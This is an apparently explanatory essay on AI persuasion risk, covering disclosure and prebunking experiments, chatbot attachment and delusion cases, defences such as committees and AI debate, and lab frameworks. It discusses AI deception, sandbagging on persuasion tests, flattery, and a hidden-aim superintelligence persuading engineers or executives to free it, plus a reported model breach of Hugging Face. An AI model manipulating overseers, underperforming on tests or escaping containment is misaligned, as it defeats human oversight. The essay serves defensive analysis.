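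Other studies have found that people dislike AI-written messages more when they know an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one study in which people rated arguments as less persuasive if they carried an AI label. In another, people considered an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Labels may therefore affect people's opinion of a message more than they affect whether it persuades them.

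Disclosing the chatbot's goal worked much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Attitude shift, in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

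People argued back more when they saw the instructions, which revealed which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its goal. The cheap-talk model helps to explain why. The instructions revealed the speaker's bias, whereas an AI label only identifies the speaker as an AI, which at least 98% of participants had worked out anyway.

Disclosure may not always work. In the bookshop experiment, people chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often when they saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people minded less about a sponsored novel than about a campaign that had told its chatbot to conceal its purpose. The warning that "some products are promoted" was also much vaguer than a copy of the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such disclosures, and that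 a disclosure's honesty depends on the organisation that writes it. If an AI had developed aims that its makers didn't know about, disclosing its instructions wouldn't reveal them.

### Attachment and delusion

Some people come to trust a chatbot deeply without any evidence that it deserves their trust. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that this trust often comes from design choices that exploit cognitive biases. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals come from the organisation that deploys it.

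GPT-4o is the clearest example of users' attachment to a model. When OpenAI replaced it with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. Their attachment seems to have depended more on GPT-4o's warmth than on its intelligence. OpenAI had earlier had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that had learned from users' ratings to flatter them.

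Chatbots have also encouraged delusions. The New York Times reported in 2025 on a Canadian man who spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it more than 50 times for a reality check, and it kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing his discovery to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. In 2022, when chatbots were far less capable than in 2025, Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient.

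The most useful figures on how common this is come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so some users would show signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT affected no one's mental health. OpenAI also made the estimates itself, using its own definitions, and such conversations are so rare that they are hard to count. Even so, at an attachment rate of 0.15%, an AI that could use any willing helper would have about a million people to choose from.

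### What can intelligence earn?

A more intelligent AI could quickly earn trust in its competence, at least where people can see the results. If its code runs and its forecasts come true, users will reasonably conclude that it is competent. It could also sometimes avoid the need for trust by giving people something they can check, because the cheap-talk limit applies only to claims that the listener can't verify. For example, a mathematician can accept a proof from a machine whose motives she distrusts, because a proof checker will accept only a valid one.

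Well-founded trust in an AI's motives is much harder to earn. A long track record helps only if the AI had real opportunities to benefit from misleading people, and if someone independent would have noticed when it did. Greater intelligence could make such trust even harder to earn, because fewer people could recognise a subtly slanted answer. But people often trust an AI before anyone has checked its motives in this way, as GPT-4o's users did, so an AI with bad motives might not need to wait for a track record.

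An AI could also gain trust by impersonating someone the listener already relies on, such as the clerk's supplier. Intelligence would help it imitate the supplier's style, but wouldn't help it get past her call to the supplier's known number unless it could also interfere with the call. This check works no matter how persuasive the message is or how often the assistant has been right before, but it fails if she stops calling after a thousand correct invoices.

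## Can people and institutions defend themselves?

Many firms make their accounts clerks ring suppliers on a known number because fraudsters have often stolen money with fake emails. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's argument that societies make this kind of adaptation to resist new ways of gaining power.

A sceptic could say that the dictators the author cites in reply were lucky, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. But an AI could also wait for a crisis, or help cause one, while supporting many ambitious people at once.

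The essay also argues that an AI might need to win over only a few well-placed people, such as the heads of AI companies. They tend to be optimistic about AI and fond of what they have built, so the author thinks a superintelligence could convince one of them that it was trustworthy. It could then reach the company's almost one billion users and the software that other businesses write with the company's models.

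Societies adapt better to a method of manipulation when more people see it. Voters learned to ignore political texts because they got so many. If an AI quietly won over one executive, nobody else could learn from it. But the executive would still need engineers, directors and officials to go along, and any of them could object. Dictators are also a biased sample, because we remember the ones who succeeded, and the essay says that most people with such ambitions fail.

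One reader of the essay imagined a likeable AI that brings together a few talented people who trust one another through it. But the same reader had noticed that the young professionals who would be most useful to such an AI seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to chatbots. Another reader thought that if everybody had a persuasive AI, power might end up more evenly spread because more people would compete for it. That would require the competitors' AIs to be about equally good.

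### How many attempts does the AI get?

Even a very low success rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This is the arithmetic behind supporting many people at once. But, as with untried tactics, the AI's chance of success falls sharply if its failures can get it caught. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of ending the whole campaign, that chance falls from 87% to about 29%. So adaptation can help even if nobody becomes harder to persuade, as long as people report suspicious approaches and somebody acts on the reports.

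### Warning people in advance

Individuals can prepare themselves. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to weak versions of a misleading argument could build resistance to stronger ones, as a vaccine builds resistance to a disease. Researchers who use this method against misinformation now call it prebunking. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a YouTube experiment in which about 5.4 million users saw 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies.

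*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which prebunking helped people tell reliable information from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and videos, which can't adapt when someone resists.

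A short warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with an AI that mostly argued against their political views. Some first read a notice saying that AI models can have motives besides accuracy, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side. The notice reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

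This fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a chatbot became less persuasive when people learned about its agenda. But a warning and labels made little difference to the shoppers Salvi and colleagues studied.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance briefings with warnings given during a conversation. In their experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics.

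| Defence | How often people followed the steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could simply dismiss had a statistically clear effect. Half of the people without a defence chose a more expensive hotel with worse ratings, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't show which defence is best.

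The warnings didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A warning can apparently make someone more careful about a decision without helping them recognise manipulation.

The largest effect comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask an AI for advice. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone towards risky investments. For about half of the participants, the software labelled the AI's manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained what the AI might gain. People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw them.

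But the software took its labels from the manipulating AI, which wrote down before each reply which tactic it would use. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment therefore shows how much labels could help if somebody knew the manipulator's tactics almost perfectly, but a superintelligence with a hidden aim wouldn't disclose them.

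### Refusing and waiting

Someone can also decide in advance not to act on any argument they can't check, however convincing it sounds. The clerk's rule about ringing suppliers works this way. A clever persuader would probably try to undermine the rule, for example by convincing her manager to abolish it.

Waiting is useful because many effects of persuasion fade, as the effects on political opinions did. SoundLogic, a gatekeeper in an AI-box experiment, had only a temporary wish to let the AI out. A rule against releasing an AI on the same day someone decides to might have prevented the release.

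There is little direct evidence on whether delay protects people. The closest test is the warning that required a written reply, which had no clear benefit over one that people could dismiss. But that pause was short and came mid-conversation, whereas a week away from the persuader would give someone time to talk to other people. Delay would help much less against an assistant that the person consults every day, since it could repeat its case. Delay would also do little against changes of belief that last, as those about conspiracy theories did.

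### Making several people agree

Organisations often require more than one person to approve a dangerous action. If each of three people independently yields to a persuader with probability 0.2, the chance that all three yield is:

0.2³ = 0.008

That is 25 times lower than the chance of persuading one of them, but still not low enough if the AI can keep trying. An AI that approached 100 such groups would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

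The calculation fails if one argument works on everybody. If the three people always react alike, there is a 20% chance that they all yield, and the second and third signatures add no protection. Now suppose the AI has only a 10% chance of finding an argument that convinces everyone, and each person's overall chance of yielding is still 20%. All three then yield about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often as if their decisions were independent.

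A shared reaction has the opposite effect when the AI needs to persuade only one person out of many. If an argument works on either everyone or no one, making it to 100 people is no better than making it to one, and the chance of success falls from 87% back to 2%. An AI facing a committee would therefore look for an argument that convinces everyone, while an AI that needed only one helper would do better to try a different argument on each person.

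Members of a committee may all give in to a persuader because they have read the same report, use the same AI assistant, or follow one another. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an experiment with 480 people in Japan, suggests that a persuader could create pressure to follow others by having a second AI join the conversation and accept the argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested group decisions on little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People read a debate between two AIs, and the researchers compared majority votes with discussion. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for individuals. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussion left accuracy unchanged, at about 62%.

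Experiments with AI judges show that discussion can make groups less accurate. When groups of three copies of the same model had to reach consensus, the copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 54% of the time, while copies in the majority changed theirs 5% of the time. Requiring consensus reduced these groups' accuracy from 49% to 44%. But discussion improved the accuracy of groups of seven that mixed different models from 58% to 64%.

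These results are about getting facts right, not refusing dangerous requests, and AI judges may behave differently from people. But they suggest that committee members should record their votes before they talk, and that three people with different sources of information are safer than three who consult the same AI.

### Can you catch an AI out by questioning it?

A natural way to check an AI's advice is to challenge it and see how the AI responds. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 people at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it gave them more statistics that supported it. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If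 they still had doubts, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

Walsh's account shows how GPT-4 argued, but not how often it changed a consultant's final recommendation. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable opinion.

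Newer models differ widely in how they respond to being challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers told models "You are wrong!" after both right and wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 169 to 166, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 131 to 49, mostly because it abandoned answers that had been right. A user who takes a firm answer as a sign of truth, or a changed answer as a sign that the first was wrong, could easily be misled by either model.

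Evidence from outside the conversation is more useful than asking the model again. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied small open models that gave wrong answers to trivia questions and repeated them when asked again. For one model with 81 such errors, asking yet again corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. When given a sentence from a reference text, models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% if it didn't. These errors were not deliberate attempts to mislead. If they had been, users would have even more reason to look up the answer themselves.

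The researchers who studied the consultants likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat. The check has to be independent of the AI, which would be hard for someone like the imaginary politician whose AI handles all her documents.

### Setting one AI against another

Another defence is to have a second AI argue the opposite case. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about Covid-19 with help from GPT-4o. Some talked to a single adviser, which was randomly assigned to argue for a true or false answer, and others questioned two advisers that took opposite sides. People were right 70.1% of the time after the debates, compared with 60.0% with a single adviser. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference.

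The second adviser was most useful when the first was wrong. A lone adviser who argued for the wrong answer made people abandon a correct one in 51% of sessions. In debates, only 12% to 20% of people who started with the right answer ended with the wrong one, depending on how confident they had been. Outside the laboratory, Gemini similarly talked the Canadian ChatGPT user out of his mathematical delusion.

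Debate also made good advice less effective. A lone adviser who was right corrected 75% of people who started out wrong, but debates corrected only 33% to 62%. Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, a lone adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left people better informed on average than the debates did. This assumes that people would have responded the same way to a more accurate adviser. A second opinion is therefore most valuable when the first adviser may be disloyal, or when a bad answer would do far more harm than a good one would help.

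In both experiments, the two advisers were equally capable copies of the same model. A superintelligence might easily defeat a weaker opponent, and two copies of it might share a hidden aim and only pretend to disagree. The defending AI can also be persuaded. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (A*STAR, 2026) reports that even leading models can give in to persistent misleading arguments. Letting a weaker AI decide who had won would not be safe either. Among the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested with no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

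### What does caution cost?

A defence that depends on recognising a manipulation tactic can fail against a new one. Other defences avoid this problem, but most also block some good advice.

| Defence | Does someone have to recognise the tactic? | What good advice it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on manipulative messages | Yes | Honest messages that set off a false alarm |
| Prebunking against particular tricks | Yes | Honest arguments that resemble the tricks |
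| General warning that an AI may have an agenda | No | Possibly as much good advice as bad |
| Refusing to act on what you can't check | No | Everything too difficult to check |
| Delay | No | Opportunities that disappear in the meantime |
| Requiring several people to agree | No, if they judge independently | Good proposals that one person blocks |
| Checking outside the conversation | No | Very little, where a reliable check exists |
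| An opposing AI adviser | Yes, but the AI can do it | True claims that the opponent makes look doubtful |

Warnings about AI manipulation can also make people reject a lot of good advice. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 AI recommendations are good and 5 are manipulative, and that a warning makes people follow half as many of each. They avoid 2.5 bad recommendations but miss 47.5 good ones, so the warning is worthwhile only if a bad recommendation does at least 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they didn't test whether their warning also weakened honest persuasion.

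Committees have a similar problem. If each of three people independently rejects a good proposal 10% of the time, and all three must agree, only 73% of good proposals get through. Losing the other 27% may be acceptable when deciding whether to give an AI access to a company's bank accounts, but not when reviewing every email it drafts.

The more intelligent AI became, the more people would lose by refusing to act on advice they couldn't check. A superintelligence's most valuable ideas might be the ones people were least able to check, and a firm that ignored them could lose business to one that didn't. This is less of a problem when the decision is rare and irreversible. A clerk who rings every supplier before changing its bank details loses a few minutes each time, and a company that deliberates before releasing an AI from its isolated computer might lose a month.

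## Which safeguards would lose their force, and which would keep it?

A clerk who phones her suppliers protects only one firm. AI companies and governments can act earlier, by limiting what a model does, who may use it and whom it can reach. They wrote most of their current rules with today's models and human wrongdoers in mind. Some of these rules would do little against a superintelligence, but others depend much less on how intelligent the system is.

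### What OpenAI and Google have promised

In 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models. Persuasion was one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

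- Plausible: there is a believable way for AI to cause the harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to causing it.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021.
- Instant or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can put it right.

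OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria, but doesn't explain which ones it fails. The company thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Meanwhile, it forbids customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

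The decision makes some sense for propaganda, which works slowly and existed long before 2021. It makes less sense for an AI that talks an engineer into copying its weights, which could happen in an afternoon and be impossible to undo. OpenAI covers part of this danger in its list of abilities that need more research, which includes carrying out long tasks without human direction, and tricking people where a task requires it. But in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion itself wasn't even on that list.

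OpenAI has since named harmful manipulation as one of four major risks in a separate document, written to comply with European and Californian rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI thinks that watching how people use a released model may work better than testing it beforehand.

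In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework on 1 September to assess its new model Astra.

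Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google also calls its threshold exploratory.

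A model that reached that level would need safeguards before public release and fairly strong protection against theft. Google advises against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. Both reasons are weaker for a superintelligence, which might need to win over only one executive and might be very good at getting past society's defences.

The threshold also covers only misuse by people. Google DeepMind (2026) presents it as a way to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour. For this type of danger, Google requires a review of the safeguards before outsiders get access to the model, but not before its own staff do. An AI could therefore manipulate Google's engineers before any such review.

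Google has a separate threshold for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, to undermine human control. This threshold does apply to risky uses inside the company, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the threshold's definition notably vague.

### What European rules require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues explain. A chatbot that invented a deadline to sell someone a £20 jumper would probably not break this rule, though it might break consumer law.

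The Act's labelling duties cover chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest (IDPC, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign a voluntary code on labelling can use it to show that they comply (European Commission, 2026).

Another voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This probably explains why manipulation is back on one of OpenAI's lists. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reports that the code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that full enforcement was due to begin that August.

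### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

One test of harmful manipulation is Google DeepMind's March 2026 study, in which Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. About a third of participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked with one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, each with a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other only to pursue its goal, without deceiving anyone or making up information.

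The first of the study's two separate measures is how often the model manipulates. An AI judge checked every reply in the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% from the version without that instruction.

The other measurement is how well the model persuades. The researchers asked people for their opinions and also gave them chances to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

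| Subject | Opinions, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both versions changed more opinions | More people invested a bonus |
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions | More people offered to sign a petition, but donations didn't clearly rise |
| Health | The version with instructions to manipulate won over more opponents; the other was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views | No clear effect |

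On public policy, the version instructed to manipulate used the eight tactics more than three times as often but was no more persuasive. People were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested many of them.

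The study has other limits. The funds and food supplements were fictitious, and participants could lose no more than a small bonus. The cards also differed between topics, and those on health looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually persuasive and the model look weak by comparison. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested a model in only one country could therefore easily misjudge its effect elsewhere.

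### Five things a safeguard can act on

Safeguards against manipulation make different assumptions about the AI, and a superintelligence would not break all of these assumptions equally easily.

| What it acts on | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Named tactics | A ban on invented deadlines | The AI has few good tactics that aren't on the list |
| Measured ability | Holding back a model that does too well on a persuasion test | The AI can't or won't hide its ability |
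| Disposition | Training a model to be honest | The training still works when nobody is watching |
| Access | Letting only a few trained people talk to the model | The AI can't break out or talk its way out |
| Outside checks | Independent testers and reports of incidents | Someone outside can spot a problem in time to act |

### Bans on particular tactics

The claim that intelligence makes safeguards irrelevant is most convincing for bans on named tactics. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that even one of today's models might change almost as many minds if a company removed all eight tactics from it. The model would still be more honest, which has some value to people who don't want a machine to frighten or mislead them.

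A superintelligence could also invent tactics that nobody has named, or mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Lawmakers could cover such tactics by forbidding the harm, whatever technique caused it. But then someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the AI, and a very capable manipulator would make that difficult.

A ban on specific manipulation tactics can still help reveal failures in training. If a company has trained its model never to invent deadlines and the model invents one, the training has failed, and the company should find out why even if nobody believed the deadline. This would work with a careless system, but a superintelligence would probably know which tactics were banned and avoid them.

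### Tests of persuasive ability

A persuasion test protects people only indirectly, by helping a company decide when to add protection or hold a model back, so it has to be roughly right. A test might understate a model's ability because researchers can't ethically cause real harm and most experiments last only a few minutes. People also find better ways to use a model after its release, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

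A more capable model could also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The European code counts this as deception. To see how much sandbagging weakens a test, suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being a dangerously good persuader, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous models that try their best and never flags a safe one.

- If no dangerous model would hold back, a pass reduces the chance that this one is dangerous from 20% to about 2%.
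- If half of dangerous models would recognise the test and hold back, a pass reduces it only to about 12%.
- If all of them would, it stays at 20%, and the test has told the company nothing.

A superintelligence with aims of its own would probably be close to the last case. OpenAI proposes either finding a test that overcomes sandbagging or assuming that the model is about as capable as it could plausibly be. A company could also label any system far beyond humans at most tasks a dangerous persuader, without testing its persuasion. That might be overcautious, since persuasive skill may not rise with other abilities, but the model couldn't avoid this label by underperforming only on persuasion tests.

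Tests of how well a model persuades people would probably remain useful for identifying dangerous models after they had lost most of their value for clearing safe ones. A model can hide its ability by scoring low on purpose, but it can't easily get a high score without being persuasive.

### Training a model not to manipulate

Training an AI not to want to manipulate people is the safeguard that depends least on limiting its intelligence. A brilliant doctor who wants her patients to understand their options is no danger to them, even if she could lie convincingly. Greater intelligence might help, because a system that understood people better would notice when a technically true answer was going to mislead someone.

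OpenAI tries to do this with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the latest version is based on five values, including being honest and transparent and facilitating human agency.

It is hard to know whether the training has worked. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies on public policy even though the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone, and different instructions raised this to 30.3%. A disposition that an operator can change with a few lines of text offers little protection if the operator is dishonest. Google also warns that someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it.

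A superintelligence with hidden aims could behave perfectly while it suspected that someone was watching, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of good intentions. OpenAI looks for better evidence by monitoring the reasoning that its models write down as they work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. But OpenAI's highest level for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that even monitoring its reasoning can't reliably show whether it is evading control.

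This safeguard would therefore keep its force if the training succeeds. A superintelligence that truly didn't want to manipulate anyone would be safe in this respect without the other protections. But nobody can yet reliably confirm that the training has succeeded, and OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on this training to prevent harm.

### Limits on access

An AI can't manipulate someone it can't reach. If an AI gets one independent attempt on each person, with a 2% chance of winning them over, letting it talk to five employees instead of 100 cuts its chance of finding a helper from about 87% to 10%. A more intelligent system would have a better chance with each person, but it could still try only five.

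Limits on personal data probably matter less for now, since basic facts about people have added little to persuasion in the largest experiments. These limits could matter more if a system had to manipulate one particular person. A company could also refuse to train models on whether they changed users' minds, which would remove the models' best way to get better at persuasion.

An AI can get around limits on access by hacking or by persuading the people who enforce them. The Hugging Face breach shows that hacking is already a real possibility. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed that sandboxing very capable models, or running them in sealed-off computer systems, isn't enough by itself to contain them. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses first.

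Ordinary security measures vary in how well they protect against persuasion. Google runs background checks on staff, which may catch a spy but not an honest engineer whom the AI has convinced that it needs rescuing. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to a model's weights, which would help even if the AI had convinced one of them.

Intelligence weakens these limits but doesn't make them irrelevant, because a company can make them strict without predicting what the AI would say. Their main weakness is commercial. A company earns very little from a model that only five people can use, so it has a strong reason to relax the limits even if the AI never asks.

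### Checks by outsiders

A company's own staff may be the first people an AI manipulates, and they have financial reasons to release it. Outsiders can help with both problems. Companies that sign the European code must involve independent evaluators in their tests or justify not doing so. They must also give their safety report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally without redactions.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has five days to report that a model has copied its own weights out of the company's systems, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health. Both deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. They are reasonable for today's models but far too long for the superintelligence that MIRI imagines, which would do about 140 years of thinking in five days.

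A superintelligence could also fool the outsiders, or persuade them directly. Many checks will probably rely on other AI systems, which can also be fooled or persuaded. There is some evidence that training can make them harder to persuade. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced by up to 62% how far models changed their opinions under pressure from other models, without making them less generally capable. That is a large improvement, but the persuaders were ordinary models, and even the best result left more than a third of the effect.

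Outside checks would keep the most value if the outsiders had little contact with the AI and could stop a release. Current arrangements don't always give them that power. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", and the post on its framework criticizes the lack of detail about when they would take part, what they would see and who could block a release.

### What is an imperfect safeguard worth?

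Many safeguards that couldn't stop a superintelligence by themselves would still be worth having. A safeguard that failed nine times out of ten against such a system would be insufficient, but if each failure meant a catastrophe, preventing one in ten would justify a lot of expense. A safeguard would have no value against a superintelligence only if it made no difference to the system's chance of success, which is a much stronger claim than that the safeguard would usually fail.

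Combining safeguards also helps. OpenAI now relies on several layers so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. If three safeguards each missed 40% of attempts and failed independently, only 6.4% of attempts would get past all three. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent against a manipulative superintelligence, because people run every layer. An AI that persuaded the person in charge of all three could have them switched off together.

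A safeguard that a superintelligence could ignore may still work well against people who misuse weaker models. A fraudster with an ordinary chatbot can't make it hide its ability in a test, the company that runs it can close his account, and a court can send him to prison. If a superintelligence obeyed its owner, courts could still punish the owner for using it to manipulate people, although he could use it to avoid getting caught. The claim that safeguards become irrelevant therefore applies mainly to an AI that pursues its own aims.

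A safeguard can also do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of escaping, and isolation reduces that to 20%. If the model passes a persuasion test by deliberately underperforming, and the company ends the isolation because of the result, the chance returns to 50%, so the company would have been safer without the test. A passed persuasion test should therefore never be the main reason for giving a very capable system more access to people.

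## Would dangerous persuasion come before or after general superintelligence?

Whether dangerous persuasion comes before or after general superintelligence affects which safeguards are worth building now, because persuasion tests are much more reliable on a model that can't tell it is being tested. If AI became dangerously persuasive while still limited in other ways, developers could measure the danger, and people would have time to respond to the first cases of harm. If superintelligence came first, the system might already be able to hide how persuasive it is, and a company waiting for an alarming test result might never see one.

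An AI could do severe harm without superpersuasion if it used ordinary persuasive skill on millions of people, or on a few who controlled something important.

### Why persuasion might come first

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no reason in the post, which Tadepalli reproduces.

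Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI-testing organisation METR, had already given several reasons why dangerous persuasion might come first in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). The main one is that persuasion needs only short-term planning. A conversation lasts minutes or hours, whereas running a company requires months of consistent planning. Short tasks are easier to train for because a developer can reward the model soon after it acts. The model can also start by imitating skilled humans, and the listener's tone gives an early sign of whether it is succeeding. Barnes also guessed that persuading most people mainly takes standard tactics, good phrasing and a show of sympathy, all of which language models are good at.

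She thought a large company could afford the feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model in the British experiment. If 10,000 people chatted full-time, they would finish in about three months.

Even so, Barnes didn't think persuasion was likely to come first. She estimated the chance that three kinds of persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, if someone spent about $100 million developing them.

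| Kind of AI | Its effect on about half of the people who used it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for several days, although someone warned them that it might lie | 15% |
| Companion | They become attached to it over some months, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' and let it filter their news | 30% |

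She called these numbers "very made-up".

Another argument, from 2020, is that some persuasive strategies may work only on certain people at certain moments. No human has enough conversations to discover which, but an AI with records of millions of similar people might. Small improvements could also add up. If each person who hears an idea passes it on to one other, and better wording raises that to 1.1, the audience would be nearly seven times as large after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰). The author still expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, and gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

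### How have these predictions fared?

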